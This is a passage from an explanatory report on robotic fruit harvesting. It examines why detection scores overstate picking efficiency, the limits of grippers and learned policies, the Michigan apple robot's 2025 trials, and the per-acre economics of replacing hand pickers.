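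The score also allows large errors in position. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the hand-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A box of exactly the right size can therefore be off to one side by a third of an apple's width and still pass. For an apple 8 cm across, that is 2.7 cm, well beyond the 1.5 cm error that the robot's suction cup tolerated in the laboratory. When the team averaged the score over stricter overlap requirements, it fell from 0.95 to 0.67.

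Most importantly, these scores leave out fruit that is not visible in the image, which picking efficiency includes. Suppose that 75% of the fruit is visible, that the detector finds 95% of that, and that the software locates 90% of the detected fruit accurately enough for the gripper:

0.75 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.64

The robot has lost 36% of the crop before an arm moves. If reaching, detaching, retracting and transporting the fruit then each worked 95% of the time, the robot would collect 52% of the crop.

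The visible share can be much lower than 75%. For *Fruit Detectability Analysis for Different Camera Positions in Sweet-Pepper*, Hemming, Ruizendaal and colleagues (2014) photographed 30 plants at two Dutch growers from up to 14 positions, and a person estimated how much of each pepper was showing. A pepper counted as visible only if at least half of it was showing, because in the team's experience a robot can't locate a more hidden one precisely enough. No single position showed more than 69% of the peppers by this standard. In the worst of the three sessions, the best single position showed 43%, and a combination of five positions showed 76%.

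The table applies the same calculation to these plants. Only the visible shares in the pepper rows were measured, and the other percentages come from the example.

| Case | Visible | Detected | Located well enough | Left for the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 75% | 95% | 90% | 64% |
| Example with a perfect detector | 75% | 100% | 90% | 68% |
| Example with better views | 90% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
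| Peppers, worst session, one view | 43% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| Peppers, worst session, five views | 76% | 95% | 90% | 65% |

In the example, a perfect detector would add about three percentage points, while better views of the fruit would add 13. This is why years of rising detection scores improved harvests so little.

Visibility also changes with the crop and the season. The worst pepper session and a much better one used the same greenhouse and variety, so a trial on a single date can be misleading. Hemming and colleagues cite a cucumber study in which three pictures of each plant were enough to detect more than 95% of the fruit, and a cherry study in which pictures from four sides showed only 59%.

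However, few of the peppers were completely hidden. When the team accepted any pepper with at least a tenth of its surface showing, three positions were enough to reach 93% even in the worst session. Software that could recognize a pepper from a small visible patch would therefore find many of those otherwise missed.

### Errors in position, light and ripeness

Leaves also make the robot misjudge the position of fruit it does detect. Zhu and colleagues tested their method on 124 apples, each photographed both in clear view and partly covered. The average error was about 1 mm in clear view and 9 mm when partly covered. The suction cup can tolerate a 9 mm error, but for one covered apple in 20 the error was more than 27 mm. The 1 mm figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the team took the "true" position from the same clear image. The camera's depth readings are accurate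 only to about 6.5 mm at one metre.

Sunlight can overexpose the picture and make depth readings unreliable, but it is less of a problem than it used to be. When the Michigan team extended a sunshade over the work area, the exposure failures seen with its previous robot disappeared. In the kiwifruit thesis, one of the detectors worked better under stronger artificial light. Picking under lamps at night avoids sunlight and needn't add time per fruit, but the grower has to run the machine at night, and the lamps don't reveal fruit behind leaves.

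Ripeness is difficult to judge from one side. In *Viewpoint Analysis for Maturity Classification of Sweet Peppers* (2020), Harel, van Essen and colleagues hung 139 harvested peppers on a plant in a laboratory and photographed each from three sides. For partly coloured peppers, the ripeness a person saw from one side often differed from what the other sides showed. Agreement was 0.18 for red peppers and 0.26 for yellow ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

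Adding a second view improved the software's accuracy by 25% for red peppers and 15% for yellow ones. These figures are rough estimates because each test used at most 20 peppers of each colour. The best single view was from below, but other parts of the plant often block a robot's camera there.

The problem is milder with strawberries. He (2024) tested a vision system in a field where none of its training pictures were taken. It scored 90% for ripe berries and 89% for unripe ones, but 82% for nearly ripe ones. A picker has to decide whether to take these or leave them for the next pass.

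### What it costs to see more

A robot can look from several positions, but moving the camera before every pick lengthens the picking cycle. Yildiz and Raja (2026), in *Receding-Horizon Next-Best-View Planning for Highly Occluded Target Perception*, measured the diminishing returns of extra views on a simulated tomato plant. A planner that always chose the most informative next view covered 86% of the target after five views and 92% after ten, but another ten views raised coverage only to 96%.

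Planning three views ahead did not help on the tomato plant. It reached 93% after 20 views and moved the camera 1.77 m instead of 0.49 m, while random moves reached 92%. Planning ahead was worthwhile only when the target was badly hidden. For a mug behind several panels, it raised coverage from 34% to 64%. In all of these tests, the robot had the target's location in advance, which a harvester does not.

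Extra camera views add less time per fruit when each view covers more fruit. If moving the camera takes one second, four extra views of a single pepper add four seconds to its cycle, but four views that cover 20 apples add only 0.2 seconds per apple. *GO-VMP* (2025) shares views in this way by planning one route to map all the fruit within a fixed time. It produced much better maps than an earlier planner that minimized movement, but moved the arm moderately more.

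Scanning the row ahead of time, as Vision Robotics planned to do with its scout, removes the extra views from the picking cycle. But the resulting map goes out of date, so the robot has to look again before it picks. Even a fixed camera adds some time, because the arms block its view. The Michigan robot saves about a second per cycle by taking the next image as soon as the arm that needs it is out of view, without waiting for the other arm.

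Moving the leaves is the more direct remedy. According to ASME's *Strawberry Picking Using AI Vision, Silicone Fingers, and a Fan*, Zixuan He and his colleagues visited commercial farms and noticed that growers constantly sweep leaves aside with their hands. He then built a robot at Washington State University that blows leaves aside with air from tubes beside its gripper.

In open fields, the robot picked 58% of the ripe strawberries without the fan and 74% with it, according to Washington State University's *Researchers design robot that can pick hidden strawberries*. The record of He's thesis, *Efforts Towards Effective Robotic Strawberry Harvesting*, lists the same figures as a "picking success rate", which might count only the berries the robot attempted. The gain is large either way. The robot took 20 seconds per berry with the fan, but neither source gives a time without it, so it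 is unclear how much time the fan adds.

Other robots use the arm to push obstructions aside. *An autonomous strawberry‐harvesting robot* (2019) describes a machine for polytunnels that moves leaves and neighbouring berries with its gripper. *Occlusion Handling by Pushing for Enhanced Fruit Detection* (2026) describes a robot that pushes branches to see fruit rather than to grip it. The robot estimates the hidden part of a fruit, works out which branch is blocking the view and pushes it away.

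Working through leaves is slow, however. In the laboratory tests for *HarvestPoint-ACT*, each pick took 12–13 seconds for lightly covered fruit and 23–29 seconds for heavily covered fruit, and the success rate fell from 88.5% to 76%. Magnets held the artificial fruit in place, and in some failures the gripper knocked the fruit off its magnet before closing.

### Estimating the chance of success first

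A robot can also save time by skipping fruit that it will probably fail to pick. Takuya Fujinaga, an engineer in Japan, built a tomato picker that estimates how easy each tomato will be to harvest, based on the fruit, its stems and anything in front of it. The robot uses this estimate to choose a direction of approach. According to a Japanese press release from Osaka Metropolitan University, it calculates the probability of success with logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

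A tomato-picking robot succeeded 81% of the time, according to Osaka Metropolitan University's *RoboCrop* (2025). About a quarter of the successes were tomatoes that it picked from the side after failing from the front. Those tomatoes took at least two attempts each, and the 81% success rate doesn't reflect the extra time. Fujinaga expects robots to pick the easy tomatoes and people to pick the rest.

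Mansour and colleagues go further and let their strawberry robot skip a berry. From the visible part of the berry, a neural network estimates the full shape 20 times, with a different random part of the network switched off each time. For each of the 20 shapes, the software calculates a score for how firmly the gripper could hold the berry. The robot attempts the berry only if

mean score − *z* × standard deviation of the scores > 0

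The researchers chose *z* by hand, from 0.75 for a fully visible berry to 1.28 for the most heavily covered. If the scores from the 20 shapes vary widely, the standard deviation is large and the robot moves on.

With real leaves covering about 70% of each berry, the robot succeeded in 52% of its attempts, compared with 37% and 30% for two versions that could not skip. The berries were plastic, and each method was tested on only 20, so even the ranking of the three methods is uncertain.

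Skipping can also leave a lot of fruit behind. In one set of simulations with only 7% of each berry covered, every attempt succeeded, but the robot attempted just 28% of the berries. In the simulations with the most leaf cover, though, the method raised the share of all berries picked from 68% to 74%. The robot can return for a skipped berry after picking the fruit around it, but these tests didn't include a second visit.

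*GDA-YOLO11* (2026) describes a network meant to make more of the hidden fruit pickable. It estimates a fruit's complete outline, including the part behind the leaves, and uses that to set the picking point. The robot picked real fruit from an artificial tree, and the researchers simplified how the fruit detached. Zhu and colleagues list estimating hidden shapes and skipping poor targets as future work for the Michigan robot, so one of the best-documented orchard machines did neither in 2025.

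### Is perception still the bottleneck?

Perception is arguably a mostly solved problem. A general-purpose model needs only a few hundred local pictures to recognise apples in an orchard, a sunshade deals with most of the glare, and a soft suction cup tolerates errors of a centimetre. Washington State University's *Automating the harvest* describes the university's robots as effective but slow, which suggests that the arms are now the bigger problem, and they may have been for some time. Bac and colleagues reviewed 50 harvesting systems in 2014 and found an average success rate of 85% for locating fruit but 75% for detaching it.

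He disagrees, and told ASME that "occlusion is the major issue". In FreshFruitPortal's *New robotic strawberry harvester hopes to address labor shortages*, his former supervisor, Manoj Karkee, says their robots can pick 70 to 80% of field strawberries, short of a goal of 90 to 95%. Heavy leaf cover was also one of the three main causes of failure in the Michigan trials, though Zhu and colleagues don't report how many failures each one caused.

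The evidence favours He for leafy crops such as field strawberries and sweet peppers. Recognising visible fruit is close to solved, but better recognition can't find fruit hidden from the camera. Further gains must come mostly from moving the camera or the leaves, which takes time, or from growing plants that hide less of their fruit. In orchards where growers have trained the trees flat, perception is probably no longer the main limit.

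## Reaching and detaching fruit without damage

Once the software has located a ripe fruit, most robots handle the long movement towards it fairly well, but many picking attempts fail in the last few centimetres.

### Planning a path to the fruit

A motion planner turns the fruit's position into joint angles and a path between them. This is quick when the arm has few joints. The Michigan apple robot positions its suction cup with three joints, and a short formula gives their angles directly. But the arm can reach some apples in only one pose, according to *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot*. If a branch is in the way, the arm has to push through it or fail.

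An arm with more joints can reach around obstacles, but planning takes longer. Bhat, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-guided Autonomous Dual-arm Extraction Robot for Bell Pepper Harvesting*, describe a machine from Carnegie Mellon University with two seven-joint arms, one to hold the pepper and one to cut its stem. For long movements it uses RRT*, an algorithm that tries random arm positions, links them into a route and then looks for cheaper routes. At first the cheapest route was the one with the least joint movement, so the planner sometimes swung an arm in a full circle around its base, which moves only one joint. The team added a second term to stop this:

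cost of a step = change in joint angles + *λ* × distance the tip of the arm travels

The software for a two-armed pepper-harvesting robot places an imaginary wall between the arms until the final approach, so that each arm can plan without considering the other. One arm can then plan while the other moves, which saves about 20 seconds per pepper. Even so, picking a pepper takes 69 seconds on average.

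In a real canopy the obstacles also move. Jamie Bell's thesis, *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, reports that an overhead kiwifruit canopy rises as the robot removes the weight of the fruit. Kiwifruit in a cluster also lean on each other, so picking one shifts the rest. A route planned several fruit ahead can therefore soon be wrong.

The kiwifruit project's original harvester could approach fruit only from below. When Bell examined the fruit it had left behind, a branch, wire or beam seemed to be blocking 67% of them, leaves hid 3%, and the other 30% looked pickable. Bell's second harvester keeps its arm low, raises it in front of the fruit and then reaches in sideways, over the obstacle.

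To test reach separately from vision and control, Bell moved each gripper by hand to 213 kiwifruit on the vine. The new gripper could get into position for 81% of them, and a mock-up of the old one for 66%. Better software alone therefore could not have brought the old machine to the project's goal of 80%, at least in that part of the orchard.

### The last few centimetres

The Michigan robot takes a full second to cover the last 10 cm, which also gives the suction time to form a reliable seal as the cup passes the fruit. The suction is on the whole way, so the cup can attach anywhere along the path and still catch an apple that is a little nearer or farther than the camera estimated.

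Pressure sensors then show whether an apple is attached. If not, the arm closes its valve and withdraws, because both arms share one vacuum pump and an open tube would weaken the other arm's suction. For the same reason, only one arm can try to attach at a time, and the second can start once an apple seals the first arm's cup.

The arm does not correct its aim during this approach because its only camera is on the machine's frame. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding a camera near the suction cup. The pepper robot already has one on each hand, but it makes its final estimate about 20 cm from the pepper and completes the movement without using the cameras again.

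### Suction, fingers, twisting and cutting

What counts as a clean pick depends on the crop. An apple should keep its stem, because tearing it out leaves a wound where rot can start. Apple pickers also have to leave the spur, the short woody shoot that bears the fruit, on the tree, because tearing it off removes future crops. Kiwifruit should come off without the stem, since a leftover piece can puncture other fruit in the bin.

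Suction and fingers hold the fruit, while twisting and cutting detach it, so most robots combine one of each.

| Method | Fruit it suits | Usual failures |
|---|---|---|
| Suction cup | Firm, smooth fruit such as apples | In crowded fruit or foliage, something gets between the cup and the skin and breaks the seal |
| Soft fingers | Soft or irregular fruit such as strawberries and peppers | The fingers need space around the fruit, and can knock a neighbour off or lose a small fruit |
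| Twisting or bending | Fruit that snaps off at a natural joint, such as apples | The stem holds, the stem pulls out of the fruit, or the spur tears off the tree |
| Cutting the stem | Fruit with tough stems, such as peppers | The blade misses the stem, or leaves a stub that punctures other fruit |

A suction cup needs no space behind the fruit. The Michigan cup pulls with about 45 newtons, roughly the weight of 4.6 kg. Some other vacuum robots suck the whole apple into a tube, but the Michigan team chose a smaller opening because it uses less energy and is less likely to draw in leaves and twigs.

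Fingers and blades need more room. Bell describes an earlier kiwifruit cutter that needed 33 cm of free space behind the fruit, which the canopy rarely has.

Bell also compared six ways of detaching kiwifruit, trying each 30 times by hand. Pulling took the most force and shook the canopy until other fruit fell. Twisting the fruit around its stem left long pieces of stem attached, and cutting left short ones. Striking the stem detached the fruit cleanly, but not every time. The two best methods were to rotate the fruit upwards, as if folding it against its stem, and to hold the fruit still while pushing the stem sideways. Both took little force and left no stem.

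Bell built a gripper that pushes the stem, which avoids swinging the fruit into space that a branch may occupy. Geared for speed, it detached two of 20 kiwifruit. Geared for more torque, it detached six, and with the most torque, it detached all 20 but took longer over each one.

### The Michigan robot's trials

Zhu and colleagues measured the apple robot's picking performance in four sessions in October 2025 at two commercial orchards in Washington. The Nicoter apples in Wenatchee grew on a flat vertical wall of trees, and the Envy apples in Yakima grew on tall, narrow trees. The robot worked on about 250 trees, but the researchers scored only 195 stops, leaving out those where they were still calibrating or adjusting the machine. Leaving those stops out is reasonable for measuring how well a working robot picks, but a grower would also have to pay for that time.

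| Date | Orchard | Attempts | Success, lower arm | Success, upper arm | Seconds per arm cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Wenatchee | 438 | 78.4% | 80.4% | 7.85 |
| 9 October | Wenatchee | 870 | 79.7% | 82.2% | 7.62 |
| 10 October | Yakima | 197 | 79.1% | 80.2% | 7.38 |
| 13 October | Yakima | 233 | 83.0% | 75.6% | 7.45 |
| All | | 1,738 | 79.7% | 80.4% | 7.53 |

Overall, 80.0% of the attempts succeeded. The rate hardly changed between the two orchards, but both were modern, dense plantings that suit robots. Renfu Lu, who leads the USDA project, told FreshFruitPortal (*USDA's next-gen apple robot targets 80 percent picking rate*) that the robot picked 60 to 80% in Michigan orchards, where the trees are often less uniform.

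The predecessor worked in two Michigan orchards in 2024. It tried to pick 607 apples and collected 487 (80%), but only 423 (70%) on the first try. Its developers didn't publish the total number of attempts, but it was at least 671, because the 423 first-try successes took one attempt each, the 64 later successes at least two each, and the 120 failures at least one each. So no more than 73% of attempts succeeded.

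On the stricter count, the new robot's 80.0% improves on the earlier result by at least seven percentage points. Some of the gain could come from the different orchards and varieties, or from leaving out the calibration stops.

The arm's cycle time also fell, from 8.29 seconds to 7.53. Zhu and colleagues mainly credit a smoother motion controller, which reduces shaking by changing the arm's acceleration gradually. This is hard to verify because the team had also replaced some of the motors and raised the arm speed from 60% to 95% of its maximum. However, each arm had farther to travel to the drop-off point in the new layout, and some steps, including the one-second approach, do not get shorter when the arm moves faster.

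The 2024 trials are more informative about the causes of failure because the team reviewed 130 videos and counted how often each cause occurred. Leaves and branches hid the fruit 207 times, confusion within clusters occurred 159 times and bad camera exposure 101 times. A failure could have several causes. The suction system accounted for far fewer, with 44 failures to seal, 22 stems that did not break and 14 apples that a branch knocked off the cup.

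Both of the 2024 orchards had flat trees, so these counts suggest that perception may still be the main limit in flat orchards. The new robot has since eliminated the exposure failures, but those caused by leaves and clusters are harder to fix.

### Retries and fruit the robot never tries

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success *p*, the share of apples collected after *n* attempts would be

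1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Retries raised the share of apples the 2024 robot picked from 70% to 80%. Of the 184 apples it failed to pick the first time, it later collected 64, or 35%. If second attempts had succeeded as often as first attempts, two attempts at each apple would have collected 91%. Second attempts do worse because the leaf, branch or strong stem that caused the first failure is usually still there. Each retry also takes another full arm cycle.

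Retries can't help with fruit that the robot never attempts, so picking efficiency can be far lower than the attempt success rate. In an extreme example from *OrchardBench* (2026), a simulated apple orchard for testing robot software, the test robot succeeded in 41% of attempts but picked only 12% of the fruit within reach. This implies that it attempted less than a third of that fruit. It also dropped about six apples per tree. The benchmark ranks robots by the share of reachable fruit they pick, because a robot can raise its attempt success rate by choosing only easy fruit. This share still overstates how much of the total crop a robot picks, since it excludes fruit that the arm cannot reach.

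Lu's goal is for the robot to pick 80% of the fruit and for people to pick the rest. The Washington trials did not report the robot reaching that share.

### Kiwifruit and peppers

Bell's second kiwifruit harvester picked 53 fruit in its first orchard test. Bell also recorded 25 faults:

- In eight cases the gripper was too low, so it pushed the fruit instead of the stem.
- In two it was too high to break the stem.
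- Five times the arm hit a branch or another solid obstacle.
- Five times it knocked off a neighbouring fruit.
- Five fruit were too small for the gripper to hold, so they turned instead of coming off.

Bell then changed how the software calculated the gripping position from the depth data. In the next test the robot picked 60 kiwifruit with 14 faults, and height errors fell from ten to three. Five fruit were again too small to hold, as expected with the same gripper. These tests date from 2019 or earlier.

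In 2018, the project's original harvester dropped 9% of the fruit and left another 35% in the canopy. Dropping fruit is arguably worse than leaving it, because a person can still pick fruit that is on the vine.

The Carnegie Mellon pepper robot had a similar problem with height. In 47 indoor trials it harvested 30 peppers, which is 64%, although the paper gives 61%. In 13 of the 17 failures, the cutter missed the stem by a small vertical distance. The peppers were real but hung by strings from artificial plants, which Bhat and colleagues say left less room for error in the cut. In simulation, where a pepper came off once the force on a joint was high enough, the robot succeeded 92% of the time.

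Both robots had to target the stem, which is much smaller than the fruit. An apple robot with a suction cup can be more than a centimetre off and still succeed.

Peppers have long been difficult for robots to harvest. Bhat and colleagues cite an earlier greenhouse robot that harvested 6% of peppers in an unmodified crop and 33% after people simplified the plants. A later robot reached 76.5%, also in a modified crop. A pepper robot's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the plants.

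### How the fruit gets damaged

A bruise forms when pressure or an impact crushes the cells under the skin. It may not show for days, so inspectors often store fruit before scoring the damage. Fingers can bruise fruit by squeezing it, and a suction cup can bruise it by pulling on a small area of skin while twisting. Pulling a fruit off the branch also harms the others on it, because the branch springs back when the stem breaks and shakes them. On the way to the bin, fruit can hit hard surfaces or other fruit, and protruding stems can puncture the skin.

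The damage a robot does also depends on the variety of fruit. In the Michigan trials, 98.0% of the EverCrisp apples that the robot picked made the top USDA grade, but only 84.7% of the Pink Lady apples did. When the team hand-picked Pink Lady apples and sent them through the conveyors, 98.6% made the top grade. This suggests that the damage came from the robot's picking rather than the conveyors, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that Pink Lady is more sensitive to suction and twisting.

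Faster motion should make damage worse. The energy of a moving arm or apple rises with the square of its speed, so at double the speed the fruit or padding has to absorb four times as much energy. A fast arm also gives branches less time to move aside. The Michigan team ran its arms at 60% of full speed in 2024 to protect the canopy.

Its own measurements, however, showed less damage at the higher speed. After a month in storage, 4.9% of the apples picked at 60% speed had bruises, compared with 2.4% at 95% speed. The share with punctures also fell, from 19.1% to 11.8%. The difference in bruising could easily be chance, since it was between about nine apples and five. The speed setting also seems to have applied only to the longer movements, while the final approach took one second in both cases. The test therefore doesn't show that a robot can grip fruit faster without harming it.

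### Do learned policies change the outlook?

All of these robots follow movements that engineers specified. A learned policy is a neural network, trained on demonstrations or trials, that turns camera images into robot motion. Researchers hope it can learn skills that are hard to write down, such as how to slip past a leaf or when to close the gripper.

The August 2026 paper on *HarvestPoint-ACT* compared five such policies on an artificial orange tree. All five learned from the same 100 demonstrations, in which a person steered the robot to a fruit and picked it. Four were general designs, including SmolVLA, a model that had already been trained on other robot data and takes instructions in words. The fifth also received the point where the gripper should close, calculated from a depth camera, and that point's distance and direction from the gripper. If the camera lost sight of the fruit,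 the software kept the last known point for a while and marked it as old.

| Policy | Reached the chosen fruit | Picked it |
|---|---|---|
| ACT, camera image only | 76% | 0% |
| ACT, with all fruit outlined | 80% | 0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 80% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 84% | 0% |
| HarvestPoint-ACT | 92% | 88% |

The general policies always failed by closing the gripper before its fingers touched the fruit. The researchers attribute this to the policies having no measurement of distance. That makes the comparison weaker evidence against general policies, because one with a depth image might have done much better. It does show that 100 demonstrations weren't enough to teach a network to judge distance from a colour picture.

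HarvestPoint-ACT's own result is also limited. Its 88% success rate comes from 22 successes in 25 attempts, on four arrangements of fruit. Magnets held the artificial oranges in place, so each one needed the same force to detach. Successful picks took 21.5 seconds on average, which appears to conflict with the paper's stated limit of 10 seconds per attempt.

The best evidence for learned policies comes from robots trained in simulation and then tested among real plants. *Robotic Strawberry Harvesting with Robust Vision and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a robot harvested 281 strawberries in a greenhouse over 130 runs. In an indoor comparison on artificial berries, the robot moved more smoothly and predictably under the learned policy than under a standard planner, which the team considered too unreliable for the greenhouse.

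But the learned part only moved the arm to the berry and then to the basket. The total also matches the number of berries the vision system located, an average of 2.16 per run, so it may include failed attempts.

*Visuomotor Robotic Pruning in Planar Orchards Using Hybrid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 28 outdoor trials, on apple and cherry trees, of a policy trained in simulation. A trial counted as a success if the branch was in the cutter and the tool was within 7 cm of the intended cut. The researchers mostly chose exposed branches and say their success rates are probably an upper bound. Pruning also tolerates more damage than picking does, because the branch won't be sold.

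Detaching fruit has gone less well. In *Pedicel-Targeted Strawberry Harvesting via Imitation Learning on a Low-Cost Teleoperated Robotic Arm* (October 2026), a policy trained on more than 130 demonstrations learned to approach and grasp strawberry stems but did not reliably detach the fruit. Its developers plan to collect at least 300 demonstrations and weight the moments of contact and detachment more heavily in training.

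*Learning to Pick* (2025) tested policies on clustered strawberries, with ten trials per policy and scene. A module that helped with the gripper's final position raised average success by about 37 to 42%, which is consistent with the HarvestPoint-ACT result. But the best policy succeeded only 70% of the time on a new task meant to be easy.

So far, learned policies have improved the prospects for reaching fruit more than for detaching it. They tend to fail when they touch the fruit, where the kiwifruit and pepper robots also had trouble. None of these tests included nearly as many attempts as the 1,738 made in orchards by the Michigan robot, whose movements engineers wrote by hand. But one or two hundred demonstrations is very little data to learn from, and the weak results may be due more to this shortage than to the limits of the method.

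## Speed, missed fruit and the price a grower can pay

A robot that picks apples gently can still be a poor purchase, because human pickers are fast and the grower has to recover the robot's price from a few months of work a year.

### Apples per hour

The number of fruit a robot collects in an hour depends on four things:

fruit per hour = arms × (3,600 ÷ cycle time) × attempt success rate × share of time working

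The share of time working excludes time spent driving between trees, changing bins and waiting for someone to clear a fault. The Michigan apple robot has two arms, each of which attempts a pick every 7.53 seconds and succeeds on 80% of attempts. It would collect 765 apples an hour if it never stopped, or about 610 if it worked 80% of the time.

A person picks 1,800 apples an hour on average, or one every two seconds, according to the Washington Tree Fruit Research Commission. Hanrahan, its director, told Courtney that the figure covers workers on ladders and platforms, many varieties and several tree shapes. It excludes the time spent clipping stems.

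In 2024 advanced.farm claimed that its six-armed robot picked 2,500 apples an hour, about three times its rate in 2023. That is one apple per arm every 8.6 seconds. If 80% of attempts succeeded and the arms worked 80% of the time, each attempt would have taken about 5.5 seconds.

Danny Bernstein, whose company is opening the site where AgriDynamics will test its prototype, told Clarridge that each arm takes three to four seconds per apple, nearly matching a skilled human picker. But the commission's average for a person is two seconds, so one arm would be only half to two-thirds as fast, even if it never failed or stopped. If 80% of its attempts succeeded and it worked 80% of the time, the arm would collect about 580 to 770 apples an hour.

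| Picker | Arms or people | Seconds per apple, each | Apples per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hand picker | 1 | 2.0 | 1,800 |
| Four average hand pickers | 4 | 2.0 | 7,200 |
| Michigan robot, if it never stopped | 2 | 9.4 | 765 |
| advanced.farm robot, company's figure | 6 | 8.6 | 2,500 |
| One AgriDynamics arm, with no failures or stops | 1 | 3–4 | 900–1,200 |

Like the attempt success rate, apples per hour doesn't count the fruit left on the tree, so growers also need to know the picking efficiency. Harrell's 1987 analysis of orange-picking robots found that speed and picking efficiency affect harvest cost the most.

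### The four-person crew

Cleveringa, the grower who had hosted advanced.farm's robot, thought in 2024 that it would pick faster than a person. He said this alone would not justify its cost. The robot had to outperform four pickers on a platform, a slow vehicle that carries them along the row at fruit height. He put the most that crew could cost at 2 to 3 cents an apple in 2023 and closer to 4 cents in 2024.

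A platform saves much of the time that pickers otherwise waste. In a trial that Farm Progress describes, workers on ladders spent 57 to 58% of their time picking and the rest climbing, walking to the bin and moving the ladder. Filling a bin took 21 minutes with ladders and 13 minutes on a platform with vacuum tubes that carried the apples. The platform was 30% more efficient after allowing for bin changes.

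Four people at the commission's average rate would pick 7,200 apples an hour, almost three times advanced.farm's claim. A good crew may be faster. In a Pennsylvania test lasting a few days, platform workers each picked 0.72 to 0.73 apples a second, the trade magazine Good Fruit Grower reported. Four people at that speed would pick about 10,400 an hour.

The figure is lower for a less practised crew. Capital Press' *Harvest-assist machines join forces for faster apple picking* (2018) describes four pickers who filled their first bin in 20 minutes while still learning to use a new platform, and then got faster. According to Good Fruit Grower, a bin holds between 1,500 large apples and 3,000 small ones, so the crew started at 4,500 to 9,000 apples an hour, well above 2,500 even at the low end.

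### Why added arms bring diminishing returns

An arm can move only so fast without damaging fruit, so most developers try to raise output by adding arms. Each extra arm usually adds less output in an orchard than the first, although all arms add equally in the formula.

Arms that share equipment have to wait for each other. In indoor tests by Zhu and colleagues, the Michigan robot's two arms shared a vacuum pump and worked 1.76 times as fast together as when they took turns. A second pump would have raised this only to 1.83.

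*Fast Heuristic Scheduling and Trajectory Planning for Robotic Fruit Harvesters* (Zhu and Vougioukas, 2025) simulated a machine with one to 12 arms picking along 50 metres of row. (This is Yuankai Zhu of Davis, not Keyi Zhu of the Michigan team.) With 100 fruit per square metre, one arm picked 0.17 fruit a second and 12 arms picked 2.21, or nearly 8,000 an hour. Where fruit was sparse, each added arm raised the picking rate by less because the arms had to travel farther between fruit.

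A heavily cropping orchard might have about 60 apples per square metre, assuming 168,000 apples an acre, rows 10 feet apart and a canopy two metres high. But the robot can pick only the fruit it can see and reach. If that is half the crop, the effective density is about 30 apples per square metre, and it falls further as the arms pick. The simulation also assumed that the robot had the location of every fruit, could reach it without hitting a branch and always picked it.

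The vehicle's speed is another constraint, because all the arms travel on the same machine. Moving slowly enough for the busiest arm to finish leaves the others idle, while moving faster makes the busiest arm miss fruit. Delbridge points out that strawberry robots have the same problem, and that the more arms a machine has, the more likely one of them is to be waiting for the rest.

Extra arms can still be worthwhile if they are cheap. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* argues that speed per arm matters less than speed relative to hardware cost. Two arms, each working at half the speed of a single arm, would do just as well if each cost half as much and the added complexity caused no problems.

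### advanced.farm's 2024 harvest

The most useful field figures come from advanced.farm's third season in Washington, when it ran two machines with eight orchard companies. The robot collected 30% of the available Gala apples and damaged 12% of those it picked. In a block of Honeycrisp that the grower had pruned to suit the robot, it collected 45%. The pruning probably helped, but the variety was also different, so we can't tell from these figures how much the pruning helped.

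If a robot picks 30% of the crop, people still have to pick the other 70%. Operators also had to ride on the robot to remove bad apples and clip stems, jobs the company hoped to automate over the following ten years.

The robot company expected each machine to eventually cost about $300,000. Julia Bringolf, vice president of Royal Bluff Orchards, said that at that price she would expect the robot to collect at least 70% of the fruit and damage no more than 5%. Kyle Cobb, the robot company's president, thought both targets were achievable. To meet them, the robot would have had to more than double its Gala collection rate and cut its average damage by more than half.

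Damage was the easier of the two problems. Cleveringa said it had fallen below 12% on his Galas, which he called a "massive improvement". By October, Hanrahan said that damage rates were "similar to people, if the orchard is trained properly". Her commission, of which Cleveringa was a member, had funded the company, so neither was impartial, but both would have had reason to complain about bruised fruit. Nobody reported a similar late improvement in the share of fruit collected, and the company closed the next year.

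### What a robot is worth to a grower

*Economic viability of robotic fruit harvesters to reduce large seasonal labor demands* (Charlton, Devadoss and colleagues, 2025) estimates a break-even robot price, the most a Washington grower could pay for a robot and earn the same profit as with hand picking. It compares harvesting an acre of Gala apples entirely by hand with having a robot pick 60% and people pick the rest.

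The robot in the model has nine arms, and each picks an apple every five seconds. One operator looks after two robots and earns 40% more than a picker. An acre yields 80 bins of about 2,100 apples. When picked by hand, 80% of the fruit is good enough to sell fresh, but extra damage from the robot lowers that to 75%.

| Per acre | Hand picking | Robot, then people | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
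| Revenue | $31,820 | $30,821 | −$999 |
| Picking labour | $2,255 | $1,107 | +$1,148 |
| Checking and hauling | $1,200 | $1,200 | $0 |
| Packing | $18,360 | $17,972 | +$389 |
| Robot fuel and maintenance | $0 | $405 | −$405 |
| Overhead and interest on variable costs | $3,047 | $2,931 | +$116 |
| Net gain, before paying for the robot | | | +$248 |

(The lines add up to $249 because of rounding. Costs that are the same for both methods, such as pruning, are left out, except for checking and hauling.)

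The robot picks 48 of the 80 bins. The grower has to sell 5% of those 48, or 2.4 bins, for processing at $64.75 each instead of fresh at $481. This reduces revenue by 2.4 × ($481 − $64.75) = $999.

Picking the acre by hand takes 120 hours at $18.79 an hour, including overhead. With the robot, people still spend 48 hours picking the remaining fruit, which costs $902. The robot works for 15.57 hours and takes half of an operator's time, which costs $205. The grower saves $1,148 on picking labour.

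**Packing.** This $389 is a saving only because fewer apples are good enough to pack. It offsets part of the lost revenue.

**Fuel and maintenance.** Diesel accounts for $308 of the $405. Maintenance is $67 and lubricant $31.

The model adds 5% to variable costs for overhead and then another 5% for interest. The robot lowers variable costs, so these two charges together fall by $116, which is nearly half of the final gain.

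The gain is small because picking is a modest part of the cost of growing apples. Labour makes up 50 to 57% of variable costs in Washington, according to figures Clarridge cites, but much of it goes on jobs other than picking. In 2019, labour was 27.9% of all costs for Honeycrisp, and harvesting was 34.8% of that labour, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. Harvest labour was therefore about a tenth of total costs, and the robot in the model replaces only part of it.

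Both methods lose money in this model, which includes large fixed costs. Hand picking loses $10,721 an acre and the robot loses $10,473. The study's main table misprints the hand-picking loss as $10,277, which would make the robot look like the worse choice. The $10,721 in the text is correct because it equals variable costs of $32,769 plus fixed costs of $9,772, minus revenue of $31,820.

### From $248 an acre to $79,046

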